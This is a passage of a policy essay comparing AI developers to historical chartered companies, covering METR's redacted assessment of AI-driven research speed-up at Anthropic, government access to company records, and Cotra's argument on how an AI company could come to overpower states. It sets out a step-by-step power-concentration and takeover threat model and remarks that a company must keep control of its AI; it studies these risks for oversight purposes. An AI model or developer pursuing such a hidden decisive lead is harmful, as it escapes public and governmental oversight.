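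METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had an unusually close look at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on tests, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

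Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic was already giving the public a simpler account than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's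 indicators.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a government that can keep it confidential. Pitt's Board of Control could read all the EIC's papers without publishing them, and Congress could give a few officials the same access to AI developers' records.

Voluntary access has other limits. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vague.

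Even full access would leave some questions open. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. A modern government needs specialists as well as documents, whereas an eighteenth-century minister could at least read a letter from Calcutta and understand it.

### Could a company outgrow the state without any grant?

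All the historical companies started with powers that someone else gave them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how an AI developer might become as powerful as a state without this. Her argument, published in June, runs as follows:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI, for example by repairing software before attackers can exploit it.
2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now within a few months of one another, so customers can choose among them.
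3. If AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast difference in ability.
4. No other company's AI could then defend people against the leader's, and the police and armed forces would have to rely on that one company.
5. The leader might instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

In an invented example of the third step, two companies are three months apart, and both begin to progress ten times as fast as before. The second company is still three months behind, but that gap now represents as much progress as thirty months did before.

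The argument holds only if several things are true at once. The speed-up has to be large and keep going. Rivals must fail to catch up by copying the leader's methods, stealing its model or hiring its staff. Greater ability must turn into practical power quickly, even though weapons need factories and materials. The company must keep control of its AI, and the government must fail to stop it in time.

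METR's assessment somewhat supports the first of these assumptions. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. At twice the earlier rate, a three-month lead equals the progress that previously took six months.

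A doubling is well short of the runaway research Cotra has in mind. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. The estimate relies on test scores, and METR is uncertain how well these reflect wider abilities. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times.

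In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Raschka's measurements are good evidence that the leaders' advantage in time is not growing. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The measurements are weaker evidence against Cotra, because a steady gap in time means a growing gap in ability when everyone speeds up.

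The companies want this acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But if several companies succeed at about the same time, perhaps none of them will get the kind of lead Cotra fears.

Many people would expect governments to step in before a company could overpower the state. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely. The executive branch might decide which models a company could release and what values to train into them. Linch finds this worrying too, because it would concentrate power in the government.

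The Pentagon dispute supports this objection. Officials moved against Anthropic within days over two contract terms, so they would hardly ignore a company that could threaten the army. China's government would be even less likely to ignore one, since Segal says there is little doubt that the Communist Party commands the country's technology companies.

But officials have to recognise the danger before they can respond to it, and they might not if the most capable model existed only inside the company and its progress reports reached them late or incomplete. Parliament took more than ninety years to end the EIC's rule after first investigating it. In Cotra's scenario, the decisive lead could open within months. The objection is therefore strong if AI improves gradually or officials have good information, and much weaker if neither is true.

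Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. They would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

The rule on sales would make a secret lead harder to keep, but it could also give criminals a dangerous hacking model. Letting the government and several independent testers use every internal model would carry less risk but give competitors and the public less protection. The rule on obedience seems easier to defend, though a model that obeys the law can still serve a government that has written bad laws.

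The chartered companies provide little evidence for or against Cotra's argument, because none of them had a product that could speed up its own improvement. Her argument depends on what happens in AI research over the next few years.

### People without a vote

Like the people of Bengal, who had no vote in London, people outside the United States have no vote in Washington, though many of them may depend on American AI. Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese ones and three from Europe. He warns that companies could cut weaker countries off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or online content.

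Unlike the nawabs of Bengal, who eventually lost their government, these countries govern themselves and can ban a product, tax it or look for another supplier. Some alternatives are also being built. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released all of it. Neither can replace the most capable systems, but an open model is a useful fallback because American companies cannot switch off a copy running in Switzerland.

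Foreigners are more exposed when the US government and an AI developer agree. The surveillance limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans. Iranians had no part in the contract talks or court cases, although Segal says Claude was supporting military operations in their country.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to consider everyone its conduct materially affects, which could include people in Iran or India. But Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce that duty. Foreigners who own no stock would have to rely on others to bring their case, as Chait Singh and the Begums of Awadh did.
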